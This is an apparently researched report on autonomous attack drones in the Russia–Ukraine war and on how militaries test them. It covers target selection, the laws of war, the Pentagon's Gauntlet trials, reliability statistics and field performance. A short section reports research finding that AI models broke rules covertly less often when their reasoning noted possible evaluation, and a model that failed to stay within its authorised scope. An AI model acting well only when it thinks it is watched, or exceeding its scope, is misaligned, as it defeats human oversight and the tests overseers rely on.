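According to Kramer, people chose the petrol station as the target and left the software to select the aim point. Hindustan Times, which relies on the same investigation, agrees in one passage that operators launched the drones towards a petrol station, but says in another that they gave the drone only an area to search, where its software looked for anything in a category it had been trained to recognise. Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* adds that petrol stations were one of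 those categories, which is consistent with either version.

If Kramer is right, whether the drone was autonomous depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only decided where to hit it. Russia's Lancet drone can reportedly do something similar by aiming at a weak point on a vehicle its operator has chosen, and the Pentagon's definition would make such a weapon semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it, and the drone was autonomous within the station. The ICRC asks whether the user chose the specific target and knew exactly when and where the strike would come. The operators knew roughly when and where it would come, but only what type of object it would hit.

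If the other account is right, the drone searched an area for any object in a category, which would make it autonomous by both definitions. Its operators would not have known whether it would strike a petrol station or a propane tank in somebody's garden.

The two versions differ in what the drone would have done if it had passed other propane tanks on the way. People made most of the decision if the program allowed an attack only at the chosen station, but much less of it if the drone would have attacked the first match. Kramer's version is more likely, since he spoke to the investigators and is specific about the station. The phrase "fully autonomous", used in several headlines about the strike, is therefore slightly stronger than the evidence supports. In both versions, nobody could call the drone back after launch, which is also true of an artillery shell.

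### Why jamming pushes armies towards autonomy

Russia and Ukraine have been developing drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. The main reason is jamming, which cuts the link between pilot and drone. With last-mile autonomy, a drone can steer itself to the target after the link fails, but only if the pilot has already marked the target.

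If the enemy can jam the link further out, before the target comes into view, the pilot cannot mark it. The army can then give up the attack, run a fibre-optic cable to the drone or let software find the target. Cable adds weight and ties each drone to one operator. Software needs no link that the enemy could jam.

A drone without a radio also doesn't give away its operator's position, which matters because drone pilots have become prime targets. Detectors that warn of approaching drones by picking up their signals can't detect it either. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reports that after a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board hit a Ukrainian installation, Beskrestnov warned that a drone detector would no longer save people.

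Outlook India points out that a drone can be hard to jam without being autonomous. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates, for example, also needs no operator link. Even when the target is a petrol station, which doesn't move, a drone without satellite signals may arrive some distance from the right spot, and software that recognises propane tanks can correct the error. Target selection is more useful to an army against a truck, because the truck's coordinates may be useless an hour later.

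In exchange, commanders can no longer change their minds, and they may not learn what the drone hit. In Zaporizhzhia, Russia could have found out from the reconnaissance drones that Antena 3 says record strikes, or from suspected spies in the city who it says report the damage.

### The V2U

The first known combat use of Russia's V2U, another small fixed-wing attack drone, was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Beskrestnov estimated that Russia was flying 30 to 50 a day, partly to train the software. Early V2Us carried a modem that used Ukraine's mobile network, and a pilot could steer them through the camera. But in September 2025, Beskrestnov examined his third V2U without a modem, the Ukrainian news site Telegraf reports. He thought such a drone could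 patrol a road or railway and look for something to attack.

The main difference from last-mile autonomy is that a V2U without a modem may attack something no person has seen. With an ordinary Molniya, a person looks at the object before the drone locks onto it. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat, and the missing modems are much stronger evidence for this than the V2U's most famous attack.

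That attack took place in May 2025 at Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle overhead and then dived towards vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have mistaken civilian vehicles for military ones, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers use them. In the second case, the fault would lie in an appalling human instruction rather than in the classifier.

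A pilot may have chosen the market. V2Us still carried modems at the time, and Antena 3 says that some V2U tests involved only last-mile targeting. CSIS treats the attack as a sign that the drones made decisions as a group, perhaps recognising one another by coloured wing markings, but concedes that this is an inference.

The Zaporizhzhia strike suggests that Russia has moved the V2U's approach to the Molniya, a much more common aircraft. CSIS puts the Molniya's original price at about $300 and cites a report of some 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025 alone. If the software works even moderately well, Russia could soon use autonomous Molniyas in large numbers. Ukraine is working on autonomous weapons too. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until shortly before the investigation appeared, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against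 fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said no civilians had died.

### Recognising a tank does not make it lawful to attack

Even when a classifier correctly identifies a tank, the laws of war require further judgments about whether it may be attacked. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. An enemy tank is normally a military target, but an old one on display in a town square normally isn't, and crew members climbing out with their hands up are protected once they have clearly surrendered.

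The attack must also be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm can't be excessive compared with the military advantage. A classifier can label a tank leading an assault and a broken-down tank beside a full school identically, even though they differ in military value and in the number of civilians nearby. Attackers also have to take feasible precautions, such as waiting for a bus to pass. Outlook India notes that civilians may enter the area, or a person's status may change, before the weapon strikes. A commander can reduce these risks by limiting where and for how long the drone searches, but can't assess the circumstances of a strike before they arise.

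Kramer reports that some experts draw the opposite lesson and argue that armies should eventually be required to put AI in their weapons, because software can check what it is about to hit and decide whether to strike, which a shell cannot do. This is a good argument if the army would otherwise shell the same spot and the software has a sensible rule for breaking off an attack. It is much weaker if the drone leads the army to attack places it would have left alone because nobody had seen a target there.

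The software may well have labelled the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia correctly. Ukrainian air-defence officials say that Russia aimed its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres, and the choice of petrol stations does not look like a software error. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian strike on Ukrnafta petrol station in Dnipropetrovsk region* (2026) reports that Russia destroyed 37 stations belonging to one Ukrainian energy group in the first seven months of the year. A petrol station is normally a civilian object but can become a military target if it supplies an army, and a camera can't detect whether it does.

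The Zaporizhzhia drone matched an image to a category that people had loaded before launch, and any legal judgement was theirs to make. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes analysts' fear that machines will now interpret the laws of war, but this drone did not interpret them. If it had flown perfectly, it would have hit the propane tanks, which might have killed more people and would not have made the attack any more lawful.

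## What demonstrations and tests can prove

What a commander can learn from a test depends mainly on who chose the conditions and whether anyone tried to make the machine fail. Russia appears to have tested its target-selecting drones by flying them into a city, while the Pentagon and Ukraine's defence ministry test theirs on ranges, where officials can count the hits.

### Who sets the conditions

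In a sales demonstration, the seller chooses the place, the weather, the target and usually the pilot. A company that releases a video can also film ten attempts and publish the best one. Foundation's film of its humanoid loading a mortar shows that the robot has done this at least once, but a buyer can't work out a success rate from it.

In a competitive trial, the buyer sets the same tasks for every company, so it sees failures as well as successes. But the companies know roughly what the tasks will be, and the target usually doesn't fight back.

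An operational test is meant to be closer to war. Ordinary troops use weapons from the production line, and other soldiers play the enemy and try to win. The organisers can still protect the result they want. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that nobody could intercept them, and his surprise attack sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next.

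In combat, the enemy helps set the conditions and changes them after seeing what works. Combat therefore provides the most relevant evidence, but also the worst recorded. Armies rarely keep a reliable count of attempts, and a one-way attack drone destroys its own data when it explodes.

### The first Gauntlet

Officials are gradually making the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition more like an operational test. The first round, or Gauntlet, began on 17 February 2026 at Fort Benning in Georgia and lasted two weeks. Programme manager Travis Metz told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in March that 25 companies took part (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026), but Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* gives the number as 26. The extra company may be Nokturnal AI. Another article on the same site, *Gauntlet Phase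 1*, notes that the programme removed it from the list of participants in February and then ranked it eighth in March, without explanation.

Soldiers, marines and special operations troops flew the drones after only two hours of training on each model. Metz told the senators that there were about 100 operators and that they had helped design the missions. *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*, Zoldi's account of a later talk by Metz, gives about 60 operators and roughly 800 flights.

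In the long-distance mission, operators attacked a stationary target up to 10 kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once. In the urban mission, they had to find and hit a stationary target among buildings, which could mean flying one room deep into a house. Companies could also earn bonus points in an optional live-fire event, but their own pilots flew the drones in that event.

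The first round of the Drone Dominance Program left out jamming and other electronic warfare, which defeats many drones in Ukraine, although the programme's website says it will buy drones that are lethal "in the toughest battlefield environments". Accounts differ on night flying. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that the programme did not test it, Zoldi mentions urban missions at night, and Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* describes an optional night strike that did not count towards the ranking. Some drones probably flew at night, with little effect on their ranking.

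The pine forest made the test harder than the organisers had planned, because the trees weakened the radio signals. This probably helped the winner, the Shrike 10 Fiber, because its pilot controls it through up to 20 kilometres of fibre-optic cable rather than by radio. The British company Skycutter entered the Shrike with its Ukrainian partner Skyfall.

Evaluators measured how accurately each drone struck, how long it took to set up and how quickly its operator found the target. The operators also rated each model and were asked, among other things, whether they would take it to battle. Metz said the answers to that question correlated with all the other data. The final score, out of 100, included an estimate of how many drones the company could produce, so it is not a hit rate. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) quotes the programme's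 website, where officials called the leaderboard "a snapshot" and explained that a capable drone could score poorly if it was hard to fly.

| Place | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skycutter | 99.3 |
| 2 | Neros | 87.5 |
| 3 | Napatree | 80.3 |
| 4 | ModalAI | 77.7 |
| 5 | Auterion | 77.0 |
| 6 | Ukrainian Defense Drones (UDD) | 72.9 |
| 7 | Griffon Aerospace | 72.0 |
| 8 | Nokturnal AI | 70.3 |
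| 9 | Halo Aeronautics | 70.2 |
| 10 | Ascent Aerosystems | 70.1 |
| 11 | Farage Precision | 70.0 |

Only 0.3 points separate the last four companies. The weather changed during the fortnight and some operators flew better than others, so the order of those four is close to random. Chance is much less likely to explain Skycutter's lead of almost 12 points. The Pentagon allowed for this uncertainty reasonably well in its orders, which fell only from 2,500 drones for first place to 1,500 for eleventh.

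### The second round

In spring 2026, the programme described a much tougher second round. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase II* (2026) reports that operators would get four days of training and fly unscripted missions against moving as well as stationary targets up to 20 kilometres away, while testers continuously jammed control links and satellite navigation. Metz promised "a full counter-UAS environment", according to Breaking Defense's *Drone Dominance* (2026). He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the task force in charge of counter-drone defences would try to knock down every drone the companies put up.

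The event at Fort Carson, Colorado, in August seems to have been somewhat easier. ExecutiveGov reports that the long strike covered 15 kilometres, that part of each run was repeated after dark, and that the drones met jamming and other defences in "separate lanes". If so, a drone could complete the long strike without jamming and show its resistance to jamming in a separate test, whereas combat would require both at once. Still, this round included an opponent, unlike the first.

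All 11 long-distance models reached 15 kilometres, but how much that improved on the first round's 24% at 10 kilometres depends on what officials counted. They may have meant that six of the 25 companies' models, which is exactly 24%, reached that distance, and the comparison would then be fair. But if 24% of individual drones reached 10 kilometres, a model with ten attempts at that success rate would have had a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. A single arrival could be enough for officials to say that the model "made it".

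The rankings also changed a great deal. Of the 11 winners in March, only Skycutter, Neros and ModalAI won again under the same name. According to Harper, Skycutter came fourth at long distance and did not place at close quarters, while Auterion, UDD, Griffon and Ascent competed and won nothing. XTEND, Vector and Swarm Defense, which had competed unsuccessfully in March, now received orders. A good result in March was thus a poor guide to results under different conditions only six months later. But besides the change in missions, companies had redesigned their drones, new rivals had entered, and the programme had banned Chinese motors and batteries.

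After the second round, Perennial Autonomy, the long-distance winner, said in a press release quoted by Military Times that its systems had "proved their operational reliability under heavily contested conditions". Operators made 1,858 flights with 23 models, an average of about 81 per model, spread over different missions. That is enough flights to tell a good drone from a bad one, but too few to prove high reliability.

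In November, the programme held a smaller contest, Gauntlet 2.5, for bomber drones that drop their weapons and return. Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026) reports that eight companies, six of them Ukrainian, competed at Camp Grayling in Michigan. Swarm Defense had developed its prototype in two and a half weeks. Such fast development is impressive, but it leaves almost no time to find out what goes wrong after 50 flights. Wear matters much more for a reusable drone, which has to survive many missions, than for one that flies once.

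The third round should begin in spring 2027, and the fourth about six months after the third ends. According to the programme's documents, these rounds will include stronger jamming, moving targets, extreme temperatures, high altitude and operators who control several drones at once.

### Ukraine's hands-off trials

Ukraine's defence ministry tested a narrower skill in September 2026. With Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, it invited seven companies to show that their software could guide a drone into a moving vehicle. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that the companies used multirotor drones larger than 10 inches, each carrying at least 2 kilograms. Each drone had to fly two kilometres before attacking the vehicle without manual control.

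In the test described in *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*, seven companies each had up to three attempts to hit a vehicle and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase. The ministry called the event the first large test of this technology with a single scenario and clear criteria.

Using the same scenario for every product lets buyers compare them, and asking the pilot to release the controls prevents a skilled human from compensating for poor software. But three attempts are very few. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least two hits in three attempts is 3p² − 2p³.

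| True hit rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 30% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% |
| 90% | 97% |

A drone that hits half the time is as likely to pass as to fail, so one company's pass is weak evidence of reliability. The seven results together are stronger evidence. If all seven products had hit only half the time, six or more would have passed in about 6% of such events, so most of them probably do better than that. But if all seven had a hit rate of 70%, six or more would pass in about half of such events. Soldiers could therefore receive an approved drone that misses three times in ten, even in trial conditions.

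The published scenario contains no jamming, smoke, decoys or civilian traffic. Letting go of the controls imitates a jammed radio link quite well, because the software gets no help in either case, but it doesn't imitate a crew that sees the drone coming and drives behind a barn. The software also didn't have to decide whether the vehicle was a legitimate target. The ministry says that a person decides whether to use the weapon, so a trial of guidance alone is a reasonable test of last-mile autonomy, though it would be a poor test of a drone that finds its own targets.

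### How many flights are enough

Suppose a drone works on any given flight with probability R, its reliability. If the flights are independent, the chance that n flights in a row all succeed is R^n. A tester who sees n successes and no failures can ask how likely such a run would be if the drone were worse than it should be. To claim reliability R with confidence C, the tester needs R^n to be no more than 1 − C. The smallest number of flights, rounded up, is

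n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The formula gives these numbers at 95% confidence. The last column assumes that each flight uses up one drone at $5,000, the price the Pentagon expected to pay in the first Gauntlet.

| Reliability to show | Flights without a failure | Cost of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | $145,000 |
| 95% | 59 | $295,000 |
| 99% | 299 | $1.5 million |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | $15 million |

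"95% confidence" means that a less reliable drone would produce such a perfect run less than 5% of the time, not that there is a 95% chance the drone is that reliable.

The formula also gives the highest failure rate compatible with a flawless record, which is 9.5% after 30 flights. In the first Gauntlet, 25 companies made 800 flights, an average of 32 each, so a company with a perfect record could still have had a failure rate of nearly 9%. A single failure raises the number of flights needed to show 99% reliability from 299 to 473.

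Mass production makes small error rates matter. At an error rate of 0.1%, 300,000 launches, which Ukraine could reach in weeks, would produce 300 errors. That would be an excellent result if the drones fell harmlessly into fields, but a catastrophe if they attacked ambulances.

Testers therefore have to count each type of error separately, on a test range where each type can occur. The Gauntlets mainly measured whether drones reached and struck the right target, and were not designed to measure how often software picks a wrong one.

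Cheap drones have an advantage in this kind of testing. The 299 flights would have cost 1% of the $150 million the Pentagon set aside for its first order, while no air force could afford to crash 299 combat jets to learn the same thing.

### Why old results stop counting

The formula assumes that the tested drones are typical of the ones soldiers will receive, that the test conditions are typical of those the drones will face in use, and that one failure does not make another more likely. Companies that choose which drones to bring to a competition have an incentive to bring good ones, so the first assumption may not hold.

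New terrain violates the second assumption. If testers fly 299 perfect missions over Georgia and a tenth of wartime missions take place over snow, the flights provide no direct evidence of reliability over snow. In the worst case, every snow mission fails and overall reliability is about 89%, even with 99% reliability elsewhere.

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo, used in the Second World War, had a magnetic exploder that was supposed to detonate beneath a ship's keel. The Navy had tested the exploder with a live warhead only twice, in 1926, and it had worked once. Engineers had developed it off Rhode Island, where the Earth's magnetic field differed from the field in the waters where American submarines fought, and many torpedoes exploded early or not at all. Every torpedo had the same exploder, so this was a common-mode failure. The torpedo also ran too deep and had a faulty contact trigger,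 and the Navy needed almost two years of war to correct all three defects.

An enemy is a worse problem than unfavorable terrain because it looks for the conditions in which the drone fails. An enemy that buys more jammers, for instance, lowers the drone's hit rate even if the drone is unchanged. An average measured on a range may be accurate for the mix of conditions tested, but the enemy can change that mix.

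Software updates also weaken old test results. Strictly speaking, a drone with new software is a different system, so its count of flawless flights restarts at zero. Engineers can often argue that earlier evidence still holds after a small repair to the battery display, but not after retraining an image classifier, because retraining may change its response to any object, including ones it used to recognise.

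Senator Jeanne Shaheen told Metz that Ukrainian manufacturers redesign their drones every two weeks, and complained that the Pentagon's six-month cycle was far too slow. She may be right, but proving 99.9% reliability after every redesign would take 2,995 drones every two weeks, or about $390 million a year at $5,000 each. No army is going to do that for one model, so an army that updates quickly accepts less certainty about each version. This is often sensible when the alternative is a well-tested drone that the enemy already knows how to jam.

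### Simulation and staged fielding

Engineers can rightly respond to these numbers that they never start from complete ignorance. They know how the motors behave and have tested the parts. They can also run the software through a million simulated missions overnight, with fog, snow and many kinds of vehicles. Simulators are particularly good at finding faults, and if the software attacks a simulated bus, the developers can learn from it without anyone being hurt.

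Success in a simulator is harder to interpret, because the simulated world contains only what its makers thought of. The million missions also share the simulator's mistakes, so if it draws smoke badly, every mission with smoke will have the same error. Developers can check the simulator by using it to predict the results of real flights and comparing the predictions with what happens. If the predictions hold in varied conditions, developers need fewer real flights, but they always need some.

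An army can gather more evidence by fielding drones in stages. It can give the first few hundred to a handful of units, restrict the drones to areas without civilians, examine every flight, and relax the restrictions only if the results are good. Deliveries from the first Gauntlet began while the programme was preparing the second, so the Pentagon had a chance to do this with training flights. Ukraine's manufacturers constantly receive reports from the front, and Nokturnal's supplier, the Danish company Renegade, says it updates its designs within days.

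Staged fielding can miss rare errors. If a drone attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 flights, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 flights will include no such attack. The army would then relax the restrictions and discover the problem at a larger scale. Jammed drones may also send back no video, so the worst flights tend to leave the least evidence. Staged fielding is still better than issuing 30,000 drones at once, but people near the targets bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

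### Fewer independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because many members did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office approves test plans for major weapons, observes the trials and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and reduced its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

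Testing continued because the armed services have their own test agencies, but independent oversight of it shrank. The oversight office, which watches more than 200 programmes, went from roughly two programmes per employee to more than four. There is no public proof that a faulty weapon has reached troops as a result, but such proof would be hard to find because nobody records the faults that a missing inspector would have noticed.

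The small drones already had a separate arrangement. According to the War Department, the Defense Innovation Unit, whose job is to bring commercial technology into the forces quickly, runs the Gauntlets with the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges. The unit also announces the results and wants the programme to succeed. It has been fairly open and published the unflattering 24% figure itself, but an independent tester would probably have asked publicly why the jamming took place in separate lanes.

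### AI models that notice the test

General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research found that models were less likely to break rules covertly when their written reasoning mentioned that someone might be evaluating them. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere, although tests can still reveal bad behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

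Most of this does not carry over to today's attack drones. A program that labels patches of an image as "truck" or "bus" cannot detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour to pass. It can still perform better on a test range than in combat, because the range looks like its training pictures. People can also build in the deception, as Volkswagen's engineers did when they wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced the car's emissions only while the test lasted.

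The problem would also affect a weapon that used a general-purpose model to interpret orders or plan a mission. Foundation's humanoid, which has a language model, is a step toward such a weapon. Testers would have to give the weapon real opportunities to exceed its orders, in trials that it could not distinguish from ordinary service.

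## How the machines have performed in war and field trials

Ukraine's forces report more than 100,000 confirmed drone hits a month but do not publish the number of launches. The few available hit rates are based on slightly different counts and come from researchers who interviewed officers, a volunteer who kept statistics on his own team, and companies that sell guidance software.

### How often piloted drones hit

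The most widely quoted estimate comes from *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, published in February 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It says that 60% to 80% of Ukrainian first-person-view drones fail to reach their targets, depending on the sector of the front and the pilot's skill. Most of those that hit an armoured vehicle fail to destroy it. RUSI's researchers relied on conversations with Ukrainian officers, so the estimate is an informed guess rather than a count of flights.

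A count does exist for one team. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a drone team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. A former Slovak officer, he found that 43% of sorties ended with the drone hitting the intended target and exploding. He also gives rates for several kinds of failure. If they don't overlap, 100 of his team's sorties went roughly like this:

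| Result | Sorties out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31 |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | 10 |
| Ukrainian jamming, without warning to the crew | 3 |
| Interference from another drone | 3 |
| Everything else, such as dead batteries and crashes into trees | 10 |

These figures cover only the drones that took off. About a quarter of those delivered had a fault that kept them on the ground, usually in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. If the crew could repair none of them, about 40 of every 100 drones delivered would have reached their targets and about 32 would have exploded there. The first figure matches the better end of RUSI's estimate.

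The team also turned down missions because of weather, technical trouble or interference. When Jajcay includes those missions, the success rate falls to between 20% and 30%, so the team must have declined between 30% and just over half of all requests. The lower rate is more relevant to a commander requesting a strike, although a company selling drones would prefer to cite the 43%.

Even the hits were less useful than they sound, because most of the team's sorties were second strikes on targets that a mortar or a bomber drone had already hit. Fewer than one in ten did something only a first-person-view drone could do. Each sortie cost about $500, so a hit cost nearly $1,200. Jajcay points out that a mortar shell costs less than $100 and concludes that NATO armies should probably not buy such drones. But he doesn't say how many shells a mortar crew needs for one hit, and if it needs more than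 a dozen, the mortar would no longer be cheaper.

His figures are also getting old. Few of his team's drones had night vision, and most used analogue radio on a handful of crowded frequencies. Fibre-optic cable removes the jamming problem, though pilots told him the cable snags and makes the drone harder to fly.

Long-range drones face a different obstacle, air defences. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarises a later RUSI study in which Ukrainian officers estimated that about one in ten gets through to a well-defended target. Russia has too many sites to defend them all, and Ukraine increasingly attacks undefended ones. The share that gets through across all targets must therefore be higher than 10%, and it depends as much on which targets Ukraine chooses as on the drone.

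### What AI guidance adds

Last-mile autonomy ought to help most with the failures that jamming causes near the target. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* claims a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes during 2026, but this is a count of hits, and the ministry gives neither a starting number nor the number of launches. If crews hit 500 times in 1,000 AI-guided attacks in January and 5,000 times in 20,000 attacks in September, successful strikes would have risen tenfold while the hit rate fell by half.

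Confirmed hits by all Ukrainian drones roughly doubled over part of the same period, from 105,800 in January to 200,218 in June (Hodunova, 2026, *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026*). AI-guided strikes therefore seem to be growing much faster than other drone strikes. This is good evidence that soldiers are getting the software and choosing to use it, but little evidence of how accurate it is.

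The best-known accuracy claim comes from The Fourth Law, maker of the TFL-1 target-lock module. The company claimed two to five times as many successful missions for 10% to 20% more money (Tech.eu, 2025, *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics*). Two months later, the company's chief executive claimed two to four times as many for 10% more (Hubina, 2025, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*).

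A fivefold increase is possible only for a unit that was hitting with 20% of its drones or fewer. On the Donbas team's figures, even perfect guidance would not have doubled its successful strikes. Of every 100 drones, 53 struck their targets, but 10 of those (about 19%) failed to explode, leaving 43. If all 100 had reached their targets and the same share had failed to explode, about 81 would have exploded, or 1.9 times as many. The module takes over only for the last 500 metres, so it cannot help drones that fail earlier in the flight.

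The company's claim may still hold for inexperienced pilots or heavily jammed sectors, where hit rates are low to begin with. Crews with the module could also accept missions they would otherwise decline, which would raise the number of hits without changing the hit rate per launch. DroneXL (2026) calculates that, on the company's figures, the module would cut the cost of each successful strike by roughly 40% to 70%. If those figures are right, even a 40% saving would clearly justify buying it.

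Nobody outside the company seems to have checked them. Defence Matters noted that no independent test data had appeared, and DroneXL said the same in July 2026. *Le Monde*, as summarised by RBC-Ukraine, reported that all of the first 10 launches in a frontline unit's tests hit. A module with a true hit rate of 74% would hit 10 out of 10 about one time in 20, so the result suggests a good product. However, it comes from the first batch, and the crews knew they were trying something new.

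The evidence on larger AI-guided drones has a similar gap. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, mostly with AI guidance. Perennial Autonomy, a winner in the Pentagon's second Gauntlet, makes the Hornet, a one-way attack drone with a range of more than 200 km. Ten thousand launches would be enough to measure its hit rate very precisely, but no hit rate is public.

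### Ground robots as porters

Ukraine's ground robots have a longer published series of monthly totals, shown below. The figures come from the defence ministry. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) gives those for January to July, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives August, and Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) gives October.

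| Month in 2026 | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| February | 7,960 |
| March | 9,072 |
| April | 11,028 |
| May | 14,059 |
| June | 16,664 |
| July | 19,969 |
| August | More than 25,000 |
| October | 31,398 |

Most of these robots are used for transport. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of them, about 95% of tasks are supply runs or evacuations and 2% are combat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a year later. Trucks can no longer get near the front because drones attack them, and before the robots arrived, soldiers carried supplies over the last stretch on foot.

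The work is slow. A soldier quoted by the Lowy Institute said his unit's single Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours per trip. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 km away. A drone hit the robot, and it briefly lost contact with its operator, but the soldier survived.

Units log only successful missions, which earn them points to spend on equipment. Bidochko describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots on their way to him before a seventh made the 64 km trip and brought him out alive. This would count as one completed mission under the rules as the Kyiv Independent explains them, although 86% of the attempts failed. The brigade was still right to keep trying, because the alternative was to send a rescue team over the same ground.

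Figures on losses are harder to find. In late 2025 the head of Tencore, which makes ground robots, said that one brigade was losing two to five a day. That brigade can't be typical. In May 2026, 230 Ukrainian units used ground robots, and if each had lost just two a day, they would have lost almost 14,000 that month. Ukraine had signed contracts for only about 22,000 between January and late August.

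Ukraine is more forthcoming about Russian losses. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) claims that drones hit over 3,000 Russian ground robots between January and mid-September, including more than 500 in August. A loss rate can't be calculated without the size of the Russian fleet or the number of trips, but the figures confirm that slow machines on open ground are easy for drones to hit.

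Other robots get stuck. Machines that do well on a test range often encounter their hardest terrain for the first time in combat, Bidochko writes, and one that works in a town may fail in dense woodland. Many early models had a control range of 2 to 5 km, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 km. When the video link breaks, the robot may stop in a crater or on an open road. Units switch between radio, satellite, cable and relay drones to keep contact, but Russia has been jamming the satellite link since mid-2026.

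### Assaults without infantry

Ukrainian forces have also attacked and held positions with no soldiers on the ground. Bidochko reports that their Khartiia unit carried out the first fully robotic operation of this kind in late 2024. A year later, army officials said that a single robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours.

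President Zelensky announced on 13 April 2026 that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) repeats the claim that this was the first recorded case, which is doubtful given the operation in 2024. The difference may be that the earlier force attacked a position and the later one captured one. In May the National Guard cleared a fortified position near Kupiansk in the same way. In July an uncrewed boat landed an armed robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where it opened fire.

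People steered the machines in these attacks. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) points out that ground robots are remotely operated and so hardly reduce the number of people an army needs, though losing a robot doesn't kill its operator. It describes them as much better suited to support work than to the infantry's job. The Kinburn robot had AI-assisted targeting, but the head of one Ukrainian robot maker estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous.

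All these accounts come from the side that won the engagement. Nobody has published a list of failed robotic assaults, so a handful of successes over 20 months could mean either that such attacks usually work but commanders rarely order them, or that they rarely work. The 2% share of combat tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade suggests that its officers see limited use for such assaults.

### LUCAS against Iran

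The United States first used LUCAS, its long-range attack drone, in combat against Iran. US Central Command announced on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes, that a task force was using low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time. LUCAS costs about $35,000 and copies the general layout of Iran's Shahed drone.

Central Command presented the debut as a success but does not appear to have published how many drones it launched, how many arrived or what they destroyed. The announcement is good evidence that LUCAS had gone from prototype to usable weapon in well under two years. It does not show how LUCAS would perform against working air defences, because American and Israeli aircraft were attacking Iran's radars and missile batteries at the same time. Nine in ten Ukrainian long-range drones fail to get through to defended Russian sites.

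### Boats that stalled and boats that didn't stop

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that the Replicator programme had unfinished products and faulty drones, and that its managers struggled to find software that could control large numbers of machines from different manufacturers. A drone that works well alone may still fail when another company's program sends it instructions it can't interpret.

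In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California that was meant to showcase its best autonomous boats, Reuters reported the following month. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, a second boat from a rival company ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support vessel pulling it, throwing the captain into the sea. He was rescued and declined medical treatment.

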